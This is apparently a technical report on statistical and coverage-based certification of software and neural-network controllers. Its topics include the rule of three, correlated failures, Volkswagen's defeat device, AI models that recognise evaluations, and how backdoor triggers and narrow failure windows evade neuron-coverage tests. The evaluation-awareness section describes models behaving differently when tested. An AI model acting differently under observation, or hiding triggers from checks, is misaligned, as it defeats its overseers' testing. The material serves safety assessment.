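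| Belief, before testing, that the car meets the goal | Factor the tests must supply | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 171 | 476 million |
| 50% | 19 | 273 million |
| 90% | 2.1 | 69 million |
| 95% | 1 | 0 |

As the last row shows, an engineer who is already 95% sure needs no road tests to be 95% sure, so anyone reading such a result has to ask what that initial confidence was based on. The usual answer is a good development process, but Littlewood is sceptical of it. He found surprisingly little evidence of how reliable the software from any particular process is, and such evidence would give only an average. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could be based on a simple safety system, separate from the learned parts, that stops the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means.

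Strong belief also helps less at aviation's failure rates than the table might suggest. If an engineer is 90% sure that a controller fails less than once in ten billion hours and wants 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a billion, the same formula requires about 830 million failure-free hours, or 95,000 years. This is about a quarter of what the rule of three requires. No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than one failure in ten billion hours, because the engineer stated no belief about lower rates.

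When failures occur, conservative inference requires more testing than the classical method. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take about five billion miles to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, with about 43 deaths expected over that distance. Given 43 deaths, conservative inference requires 79 billion miles, even for an engineer who began 90% sure that the vehicles met the much safer goal.

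### A backup that may be perfect

Another way to address the billion-hour problem is to divide the claim between two systems. Littlewood set out an early form of this argument and later developed it with the computer scientist John Rushby. A complex primary system works alongside a backup simple enough that engineers might prove it correct. Because the proof could be wrong or omit something that matters, they assign a probability that the backup is perfect, meaning that it will never fail.

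If the backup is perfect, the pair cannot fail. If it is not, Littlewood assumes the worst, which is that it fails whenever the primary does. The pair then fails on a given demand with probability

P(primary fails) × P(backup is not perfect)

If the primary fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, multiplying the two gives a figure of one in a million for the pair. Testing could support the primary's failure rate, but confirming the figure for the pair by testing them together would take millions of demands.

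Multiplying the two figures assumes that they are independent. That assumption is unsafe for two ordinary versions of a program, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. It is more plausible here because the backup is either perfect or not, regardless of the input.

The 1% is the hardest part of the argument to justify. An engineer could defend it with a record of similar backups that had passed similar proofs and never shown a fault, but by the rule of three that record would have to include about 300 of them. The argument could suit a learned controller with a simple monitor that can override it, but not one with a large network as the backup, because the claim of perfection depends on the backup being simple and proved correct.

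### When the count is valid

All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble future use, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs must be identical, "not merely similar". Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it shows its internal data to a technician and stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The maintainers know the combination, but the customer may not, and the operating records omit it because technicians' sessions don't count as normal use. If the customer's own equipment occasionally sends that combination, it will act as an unintended trigger and the software will fail, despite a long and accurate record of success under almost the same conditions.

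Test results can also depend on conditions that nobody recorded. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had tried to keep a program from depending on GPS signals and assured assessors that it did not use them. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Testing with a good signal would not have revealed the dependence, however long it continued.

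Testing also requires a reliable way to tell whether each output is correct, which software engineers call an oracle. If the oracle detects only one failure in ten, n tests with no detected failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of 30/n instead of 3/n. For the prototype HCAS networks, the original decision table gives the correct answers at its grid points, but no such table exists for detecting runways in camera images. In Ashmore's equipment, which checked a conventional algorithm against a formal specification, the oracle took most of the running time. Without it, the algorithm could have run about a million cases a second on each core instead of 320.

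The tests must also be independent, and near-identical sensor readings from a single encounter are not. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative inference to dependent tests by adding a second unknown, the probability that a failure immediately follows another failure. A simpler precaution is to count each whole flight or encounter as one test, though this makes n much smaller.

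### Why retraining restarts the count

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ uses the same p for every test, so the controller must not change during testing. Littlewood's advice to treat a repaired program as new applies even more to a neural network. A programmer who changes one line can show which functions use it, but retraining can alter every weight and may introduce errors in one kind of encounter while improving another. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that engineers probably cannot use data from earlier versions of a learned component to support a reliability claim, because they cannot explain how the models work.

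Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles a new version must drive if evidence from the old version is carried over. Suppose that version A has driven the 69 million miles without a death and that the company wants to make the same claim about version B. If the engineer is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. If the engineer is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million. At 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than A needed. This is because the engineer had a direct 90% belief in A's safety but knows B only through the comparison with A, and a one-in-five doubt about that comparison outweighs any evidence A's miles could provide.

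The same calculation applies if an unchanged car moves to another city. A company that retrains its controller every month could therefore accumulate a large total of test driving without ever having enough evidence about the version on the road.

### What driverless mileage can support

When Kalra and Paddock published their figures, driving 275 million miles was impractical for a test fleet, because a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed more than 12 years. Commercial service has since covered nearly that distance. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. A 2025 research paper on its crash record covered 56.7 million miles, and Waymo (2026) gave a total of more than 220 million to the end of March.

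The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

This is strong evidence about crashes that happen often. The top row corresponds to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is still only about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. Waymo publishes the data behind the comparison, which draws on crash reports required by the US road-safety regulator. The human figures exclude freeways, neither side includes much snow, and Waymo leaves a crash out of the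 top row if it cannot obtain the police report. None of these weaknesses seems large enough to account for a twentyfold difference.

The evidence about deaths alone is much weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would be slightly too short to show with 95% confidence that Waymo's cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Showing that would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million miles with one.

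The measured fatality rate also depends on which deaths count. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its total would include such a death. An engineer measuring how often the controller makes a fatal mistake might exclude it.

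Testing cannot practically demonstrate rates far below the human one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a mature driverless car might cause one death in ten billion miles, and demonstrating that rate would take 30 billion miles without a death. Aviation measures failure rates per hour, and driving 271 million miles at an average of 25 miles per hour takes about 11 million hours. If a given kind of failure has never occurred in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its rate of about 3 in ten million per hour, nearly 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft. A fault as rare as the one in Case A would have had a one-in-three chance of not appearing in that time.

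The fleet's total mileage also combines successive software releases, so it describes Waymo's record better than it describes the current controller. The fleet had already passed 220 million miles when one of its robotaxis drove onto a flooded road in April 2026. Waymo bases its decision to release new software on a separate safety case, a structured argument with evidence from before the release, rather than on the crash comparison. It uses the mileage as a check afterwards.

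### A proposal to certify by statistical bounds

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose basing AI regulation on a statistical upper limit on a system's probability of failure. A public authority would first set an acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, ε. The developer would then have to show that the probability of failure within that range is at most δ. The test doesn't require access to the network's weights, so an outside body could run it.

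The worked example is an automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. Testers choose images that the network classifies correctly and make many copies of each, adding random glare, lens scratches or sensor noise. For every copy, they record the highest score the network gives to a wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or do so after a standard transformation, the testers fit the curve and use it to estimate the probability that a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure. They then average these probabilities over the images and use Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

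Fitting a curve assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data. This assumption lets the method estimate the probability of failures that no tester has seen, and so appear to avoid the rule of three. But a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the average, where a few thousand samples provide no information. To support the method, Levy and Perl cite an experiment on small collision-avoidance networks in which its estimates came within 1% of the exact answers. In another experiment, on a language model, the error was 0.17 percentage points. Both results are good for ordinary failure rates, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

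The margin for sampling error is a bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl set δ at 10⁻⁹ and note that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the number of samples in advance, but they do not give the number. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, it is ln(100) ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2 × 10¹⁸ images, each with its own set of disturbed copies. The ordinary rule for failure-free tests requires only 4.6 billion. The units also do not match, because δ is a rate per hour of driving and the test measures a probability per image. The braking example demonstrates the procedure but includes no results from a real vehicle.

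The proposal is more useful for less demanding thresholds, particularly because it gives a public number that a second laboratory can check. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a material update to the system requires a new certificate and that a change in operating conditions invalidates the old one. They also acknowledge that random sampling can miss a "narrow but catastrophic" weakness and so certify an unsafe system. They exclude deliberate attacks because the method treats failures as random events, as aviation does.

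## What does independence add to testing?

Under the rule of three, a failure-free hour counts the same no matter who runs the test. Regulators still want people other than the developers to do some of the checking. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that testers recognise failures, and developers can be wrong about both without noticing. Another person, laboratory, data set or program may not have the same errors.

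| Independence of | What it means | Error it guards against | Error that can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | The testers did not write the system | A developer misreads a requirement and tests against the same misreading | The tester misreads it in the same way |
| Organisation | An outside laboratory or authority runs or judges the tests | A company passes its own product to meet a deadline or win a sale | The official procedure never exercises the fault |
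| Data | The developer has never seen the test cases | The system fits the known cases and little else | Both collections lack the same situation |
| Design | Separate teams build several versions | One team makes a mistake that the others avoid | Most teams make it |

Testing can be independent in its people, its organization or its data, and it can have one of these without the others. DO-178C's independence objectives require someone other than the developer to verify the work, but that person can be a close colleague. An outside laboratory may run only scenarios that the developer supplied. Unseen test data also loses its independence with reuse, because a developer who retrains a controller after each result on the same test set gradually fits the controller to that set.

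Independence of design is the easiest to measure, because researchers can run all versions on the same inputs and count how often they fail together.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Testers can also compare the outputs of two versions and investigate only the disagreements, which seems to remove the need for an oracle. Both uses depend on the versions rarely giving the same wrong answer.

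Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a simple anti-missile program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

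Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Shared teaching does not explain the overlap, which also occurred between universities. One Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs on which one Virginia program failed. If the two had failed independently at the same rates, they would have failed together less than once, on average. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, several students forgot one of the two ways the points can line up.

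### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the student programmers had followed no rigorous development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the program was too small for the versions to differ much. They also said their own experiments had given different results.

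Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, far less often than the programs in those UCLA experiments that had published a failure rate. The 200 tests were an entry check for the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. The critics' main counterexample, a UCLA study of six programs, had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. The study had not tested statistically for independence. Its specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for diversity than Knight and Leveson's short one. Finally, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

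The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence, but it does not show how much overlap to expect between professional teams, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they studied. Diversity can still improve reliability. When their programs were grouped in threes and decided by majority vote, the groups failed on about 0.004% of inputs, roughly an eighteenth of the average failure rate for a single program. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood accordingly recommend diverse versions as a way to build reliable systems, but warn that assessing the reliability of a particular pair can be as hard as assessing a single black box.

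In their reply, Knight and Leveson suggest that if programmers tend to make a certain mistake, people who write test data may tend to make it too. They cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind coincident failures. In the UCLA study, developers removed 82 faults before acceptance, including one identical pair. Later tests found only five more, two of which were identical. The numbers are small, but they suggest that testing removes individual mistakes more readily than shared ones.

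AI coding tools have not removed the problem. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. Many of the programs drew a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Voting among groups of three programs still cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if similar AI models write and test the software, the tester will tend to miss the flaws that the writer introduced.

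### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose two versions each fail on one in 10,000 inputs. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same input with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million. If a tenth of one version's failures occur on inputs where the other also fails, the probability is 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, or once in 100,000. Both versions then fail together only ten times less often than a single version fails, and a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent.

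Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two systems with error rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two systems' errors, which is zero if they are independent. In the example ρ is about 0.1, so the first term is 10⁻⁸ and the second is 10⁻⁵. Correlation matters less when errors are common. If two systems are each wrong 30% of the time, the same correlation adds only about two percentage points to the 9% chance that both would be wrong if their errors were independent. When both error rates fall by a factor of ten, the first term falls by a factor of 100 but the second by only about ten, so for rare failures almost all of the chance that both are wrong comes from the correlation.

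Measuring such a small correlation takes as much testing as measuring the pair's failure rate directly. To support the figure of 10⁻⁸, testers would have to show that at most one in 10,000 of the first version's failures is shared. By the rule of three, that takes 30,000 failures with none shared. Collecting them takes 300 million inputs, the same number needed to test the pair directly.

Butler and Finelli give the example of two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. An engineer who assumes the failures are independent expects a joint failure once in ten billion hours. If the true rate is once in ten million hours, the engineer is wrong by a factor of a thousand, yet a hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence at ordinary failure rates but can never confirm it at the rates aviation needs.

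### Do separately trained networks fail independently?

Neural networks have more in common with each other than programs written by different people do. Developers often train networks on the same public data and choose from a few standard architectures, and some inputs are hard for any network.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how often different networks make errors on the same objects when detecting vehicles and pedestrians in images from a driving simulator. One network was wrong on 19.4% of objects on average, either missing them or reporting objects that were not there. When they added a second network with a different architecture, both were wrong on 9.6%, compared with the 3.8% expected if the two were equally accurate and their errors independent. With five networks, all were wrong on 4.4%, compared with about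 0.03% under the same assumptions.

Two networks from the same family, YOLO, shared errors on 14.5% of objects, while the best-matched pair of different architectures shared errors on 7.1%. Changing only the input helped less. One network using five cameras left shared errors on 9.7% of objects, about the same as two different networks using one camera. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), sensors that work on different physical principles reduce common failures but do not eliminate them.

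Medical image classifiers show a similar pattern. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) counted the skin images that every one of its classifiers got wrong, then reshuffled the errors at random 100,000 times. No reshuffling produced a comparable number. The overlap might come from shared training data and architectures, or from the images themselves. If the images are the cause, training another network would not help.

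The largest comparisons involve language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. A majority vote can therefore be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

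Buying from different suppliers brings only a modest gain. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from the internal activity of 15 language models whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. If the same correlations held for controllers that fail once in 10,000 inputs, pairing different families would cut joint failures by a little over a quarter. Nobody has shown that they do, since all of these measurements come from systems that fail often.

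Attackers can exploit what networks have in common. An adversarial example made for one network often fools others with different architectures and training data, an effect that researchers call transfer and that *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) traces back to Szegedy and colleagues' original work. *Almost for Free* (2026) tuned simple image filters to fool one of three standard classifiers and found that they generally worked on the other two. The filter made for the Inception network succeeded almost three times as often on another, ResNet, as on Inception itself. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a substitute network without access to the real controller, and a backup network may fail on the same input. (A backdoor in one network is a better case for diversity, because a second network trained on clean data would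 not contain it.)

### Software that recognised the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests, in which a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published schedule of speeds. According to a notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015, the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls in full during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The notice covered about 482,000 cars.

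Outsiders had found the problem while studying something else. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure how clean modern diesels were in everyday driving. The engineers put portable measuring equipment in two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, while the BMW generally met it. But both Volkswagens passed on the rollers at California's air regulator. The regulator then ran one phase of the official test schedule repeatedly, and the emissions climbed.

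More runs of the official test would not have exposed the software. If the software suppresses the behaviour in every test it recognises, repeating those tests will never reveal it. Even an honest laboratory would have got the same passing result from the same schedule. The West Virginia engineers succeeded because they had no stake in the result and measured under conditions that the software did not recognise as a test.

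The case makes independent testing look better at finding rare failures than it is. The cars exceeded the limit in ordinary driving, so a few trips were enough to reveal the problem. The same engineers could have driven for years without encountering a fault that appears once in ten million hours.

### AI models that recognise evaluations

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their software to detect tests, but some AI models have learned to tell evaluations from real use without anyone programming them to. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes wrote during safety tests that they looked like tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research found the same year that recognising a test made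 models less likely to take covert actions, such as withholding information from their users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the ability to distinguish tests from real use as increasingly common.

These findings make test results weaker evidence for predicting failures in use, because a model that responds to the difference between testing and use may fail at a different rate in each. If a controller responds only to its current input, the two failure rates can differ by at most the total variation distance between the input distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. If one real input in a thousand contains a kind of sensor noise that the simulator never produces, this distance is at least 0.001, and a controller that never fails in the simulator could still fail on one in a thousand real inputs. For this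 limit to support a target failure rate near one in a billion, the two distributions would have to be almost identical.

A small collision-avoidance network has no concept of an evaluation, so the evidence from language models does not apply to it directly. But training could accidentally produce a similar effect. If a simulator's sensor readings are cleaner than real ones, reinforcement learning can produce a controller that behaves well only on clean readings. Testers can narrow the gap by replaying recorded flights and comparing the controller's behaviour in service with its behaviour in the tests. They can also keep some test conditions secret from the developer.

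### What a hundred laboratories could add

A second laboratory adds most when it does not repeat the first one's work. It can question the developer's assumptions about traffic, it loses nothing if the product fails, and it can test encounters that are new to the controller. Any of these advantages might lead it to a single test that exposes the accidental flaw in Case A.

Repetition adds much less. If a hundred laboratories each flew the controller for 100,000 hours in realistic traffic, their combined hours would be about as many as Waymo's fleet has driven, still far too few to test against aviation's limit. If they all used the same traffic model and it left out the kind of encounter in Case A, none of them could find the flaw. All hundred would almost certainly miss the 64-bit pattern in Case B.

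## Does structural coverage mean anything for a neural network?

If the trigger in Case B were ordinary code, a coverage tool could expose it as instructions that no test had run, but a neural network contains no such instructions. Since 2017, researchers have proposed measures that count neurons instead of lines of code, and others have tested whether a high score means anything.

### One test covers all the code

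The program that runs a trained network is short. For each neuron, it does this:

`sum := bias;`
`for each input i: sum := sum + weight[i] * input[i];`
`if sum > 0 then output := sum else output := 0;`

The program repeats these lines for every neuron, whatever the sensor readings are. A neuron is "on" if its output is positive and "off" if its output is zero. One test that leaves some neurons on and others off runs every line and takes both branches of the "if", so it achieves full statement and decision coverage. It also achieves full MC/DC, because the decision has only one condition.

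An untrained network or one with a backdoor would get the same code coverage score as a properly trained one, because they all run the same code and differ only in their weights, which the program reads as data. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, add that every test also exercises almost every neuron. Inputs differ in how large they make the neurons' outputs.

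A developer could remove the loops and write a separate "if" for each neuron. Decision coverage would then require every neuron to be on in one test and off in another, which a few tests can often achieve. A stricter tester might treat every combination of on and off states as a separate path through the program. This would reveal far more, because within one combination each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so a handful of tests would show how the network behaves throughout it.

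The number of combinations can be as high as 2ⁿ for n neurons. A small collision-avoidance network with five layers of 50 neurons has up to 2²⁵⁰, or about 10⁷⁵. Many of these can never occur, but working out which ones can is a hard problem. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) calls running one test per combination computationally intractable. The measures that researchers have proposed instead all aim to require more than one test but far fewer than 10⁷⁵.

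### Counting neurons instead of lines

Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 with a testing tool called DeepXplore. Let f(n, x) be the output of neuron n on input x, T the set of tests, N the number of neurons and t a threshold, often zero. Then

NC = |{n : f(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / N

where the vertical bars mean "the number of". This is a rough equivalent of statement coverage, and it is about as easy to achieve. When Usman and colleagues ran the standard test images through several image classifiers, two of the networks reached 100% at a threshold of zero. In another of their experiments, 800 images of a single handwritten digit were enough. The score also depends heavily on the threshold. For one small network it fell from 100% to 24% when they raised the threshold from 0 to 0.75.

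Later measures take account of how large a neuron's output is. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual definitions. The tester first runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest output. For k-multisection neuron coverage, the tester divides this range into k equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach:

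KMNC = Σ (sections of neuron n's range that some test reaches) / (k × N)

The sum is over all neurons. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs outside the range. If tests push U neurons above their highest training output and L neurons below their lowest, then

NBC = (U + L) / (2N)

Strong neuron activation coverage uses only the upper end and equals U / N. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer in at least one test. A high k-multisection score means the tests explore the activation range seen in training, and a high boundary score means they go beyond it.

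All of these treat neurons one at a time. Sun and colleagues wanted something closer to MC/DC, which requires each condition to change its decision's outcome on its own. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Two tests cover a pair of neurons, one in each layer, if the change between the tests fits one of four patterns:

| Variant | Neuron in the earlier layer | Rest of the earlier layer | Neuron in the later layer |
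|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Switches on or off | No neuron switches | Switches on or off |
| Sign-value | Switches on or off | No neuron switches | Does not switch, but its value changes a lot |
| Value-sign | Does not switch, but its value changes a lot | No neuron switches | Switches on or off |
| Value-value | Does not switch, but its value changes a lot | No neuron switches | Does not switch, but its value changes a lot |

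For any of the variants, coverage is

M = (pairs that some two tests in T cover) / (all pairs of neurons in adjacent layers)

Sun and colleagues illustrate sign-value coverage with a toy network. When its two inputs change from 0 and −1 to 0.1 and −0.1, the first neuron in one layer switches on and the other two do not switch. The second neuron in the next layer falls from 12 to 2.1, a factor of 5.7. The tester chooses how large a change must be to count. In their experiments, they required a factor of two for sign-value coverage and five for value-value coverage, and they admit that these choices are experimental.

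### A network with a narrow window

A very small network shows what these measures can miss. It has one input, s, between 0 and 1, and the correct output is s itself. Three neurons together compute

b(s) = (1/e) [ReLU(s − a) − 2 ReLU(s − a − e) + ReLU(s − a − 2e)]

Here ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and zero otherwise, a is 0.5 and e is 10⁻⁶. The network outputs s + 5b(s).

Up to s = a, all three neurons are off and b is 0. Between a and a + e, only the first neuron is on, and the factor 1/e makes b climb from 0 to 1 as s rises by one millionth. The second neuron then switches on with twice the weight and the opposite sign, so b falls back to 0. From a + 2e onwards, the third neuron is also on and the three cancel, because (s − a) − 2(s − a − e) + (s − a − 2e) = 0. The output is therefore correct everywhere except in a window two millionths wide.

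| s | Neurons on | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5000005 | First | 3.0000005 | 0.5000005 |
| 0.500001 | First | 5.500001 | 0.500001 |
| 0.5000015 | First and second | 3.0000015 | 0.5000015 |
| 1 | All | 1 | 1 |

Between them, the tests s = 0 and s = 1 switch every neuron both off and on, and both give the right output. So neuron coverage is 100%, and so is decision coverage if each neuron has its own "if". Boundary coverage doesn't help, because inside the window the first neuron's output is at most 0.000002, well within its ordinary range of 0 to 0.5. K-multisection coverage with 1,000 sections doesn't help either. Each section of the first neuron's range is 0.0005 wide, and the section that contains the window also contains zero, so the test s = 0 already covers it. The tester would need about 500,000 sections for one to lie wholly inside the window.

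Random testing would do better than any of these measures here. A random value of s has a two-in-a-million chance of landing in the window, so 1.5 million tests would give a 95% chance of at least one hit. But the network's builder can make e a thousand times smaller, and the tester would then need 1.5 billion tests for the same chance.

The MC/DC variants are different because they require a tester to switch the first neuron alone between two tests. In one test the first neuron is off, so s is at most 0.5 and the second and third neurons are off too. In the other the first neuron must be on while the second is still off, which happens only if s is above 0.5 and no higher than 0.500001, inside the window. The pair of the first neuron and the output stays uncovered until somebody runs such a test.

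Sign-value coverage is the variant that fits, because sign-sign coverage would require the output to change sign, and the output never becomes negative. The definition of a large change also matters. If it means a factor of two, the tests s = 0.1 and s = 0.5000000001 are enough. The second test barely enters the window and gives an output of 0.5005, which a tester could accept as nearly right. If the tester instead requires the output to change by at least 1, the second test must produce an output that is wrong by about 0.5 or more.

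### Why the method is hard to use on large networks

With three neurons, it is possible to work out the missing test by hand, but in a large network almost any change to the input switches many neurons at once. Suppose each neuron in a layer has a 10% chance of switching between two tests, independently of the others. In a layer of 50 neurons, the 49 that are not under test all stay the same about 0.6% of the time. In a layer of 4,096, a size found in some well-known image classifiers, the chance that all the others stay the same is about one in 10¹⁸⁷. Choosing inputs that are closer together makes unwanted switches less likely, but it also makes the neuron under test less likely to switch.

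Sun and colleagues therefore construct the tests directly. One method starts from an existing test and keeps each neuron on or off as it was, except for those that have to change. This reduces the relevant part of the network to linear equations and inequalities, so a standard solver can look for an input that satisfies them. They tried the method on ten small networks that read handwritten digits, with hidden layers of 21 to 99 neurons, and reached between 86.7% and 100% sign-sign coverage. The tests did expose weaknesses, since between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs in the sign-sign sets were adversarial examples.

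The solver is too slow for networks with millions of neurons, so for those Sun and colleagues use a search that follows the network's gradients, the directions in which its outputs change fastest. If the search finds no test for a pair, the tester can't tell whether no suitable input exists or the search missed one, and only the second would be a reason for concern. Sun and colleagues also let testers group neurons into "features" and switch a whole group at a time, which leaves fewer pairs to test but makes the measure coarser.

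Even measuring the coverage of an existing test set takes a lot of computation, because the tool has to compare tests two at a time. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Antidote or Placebo?* that the computation for sign-sign coverage grows with the square of the number of tests and the square of the number of neurons. They left sign-sign coverage out of their study of language models partly for this reason.

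Ordinary test sets fall far short of full coverage. Usman and colleagues grouped neurons to make the measurement practical and found sign-sign coverage between 6% and 44% on five networks. One of them, TinyTaxiNet, uses a small runway image to estimate how far an aircraft's nose is from the centre line. Its 7,386 test images covered 28% of the pairs.

A network could reach full coverage and still contain a trigger, because a pair needs no further testing once two tests have covered it. In a network with many inputs, a neuron may switch by itself at thousands of harmless points in the input space and at only one harmful point, and a tester who finds a harmless point has met the requirement.

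It is also unclear how an engineer should respond to a coverage gap, because a neural network has no unexecuted lines to trace to a requirement. About a third of TinyTaxiNet's neurons never activated in any of its tests. Usman and colleagues suggest that such a neuron is either unnecessary, in which case developers can remove it, or a sign that the tests are inadequate. An engineer cannot tell which by reading the neuron's weights. A backdoor that relied on a single dedicated neuron would leave this kind of gap, but among many harmless ones, and an attacker could avoid leaving it by using neurons that ordinary inputs also activate.

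### Measuring coverage with a known trigger

Usman and colleagues used their tool DNNCov to test directly whether coverage responds to a backdoor. They put a small white square in the bottom right corner of 600 of the 60,000 images used to train a digit-reading network. The trained network read 98.6% of ordinary test images correctly, but it read digits with the square as 7s. Its accuracy on images with the square was about 10%, roughly what it would score by always answering "7".

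They measured the coverage of 1,000 clean test images in 14 ways. Then they made six more test sets of the same size, replacing 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 10% of the clean images with images that had the square. A measure that is good at distinguishing tests that expose defects should rise as the share of these images increases.

| As images with the trigger came in, coverage | Measures |
|---|---|
| Rose | k-multisection (10 and 1,000 sections), top-1,000 neuron, neuron boundary, strong neuron activation |
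| Fell | Top-10 neuron, neuron coverage at threshold 0.5, sign-value, value-sign |
| Barely changed | Neuron coverage at thresholds 0.2 and 0.75 |
| Stayed at 100% | Neuron coverage at threshold 0, value-value |
| Stayed at 0% | Sign-sign |

The scores that stayed at 100% are the strongest evidence against using coverage the way certification does. The clean images alone gave complete neuron coverage and complete value-value coverage of a network with a working backdoor. Some other scores fell because each new image replaced a clean one, whose contribution to coverage was lost.

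The rise in boundary coverage evidently reflects activity that the square produced and ordinary digits did not. With only clean images, at most one test pushed any given neuron past a particular end of its training range, but when the set included 100 triggered images, about 65 tests pushed the same neuron past the same end. However, Usman and colleagues scaled each measure's changes to that measure's largest change, so their main comparison shows the direction of each effect but not its size.

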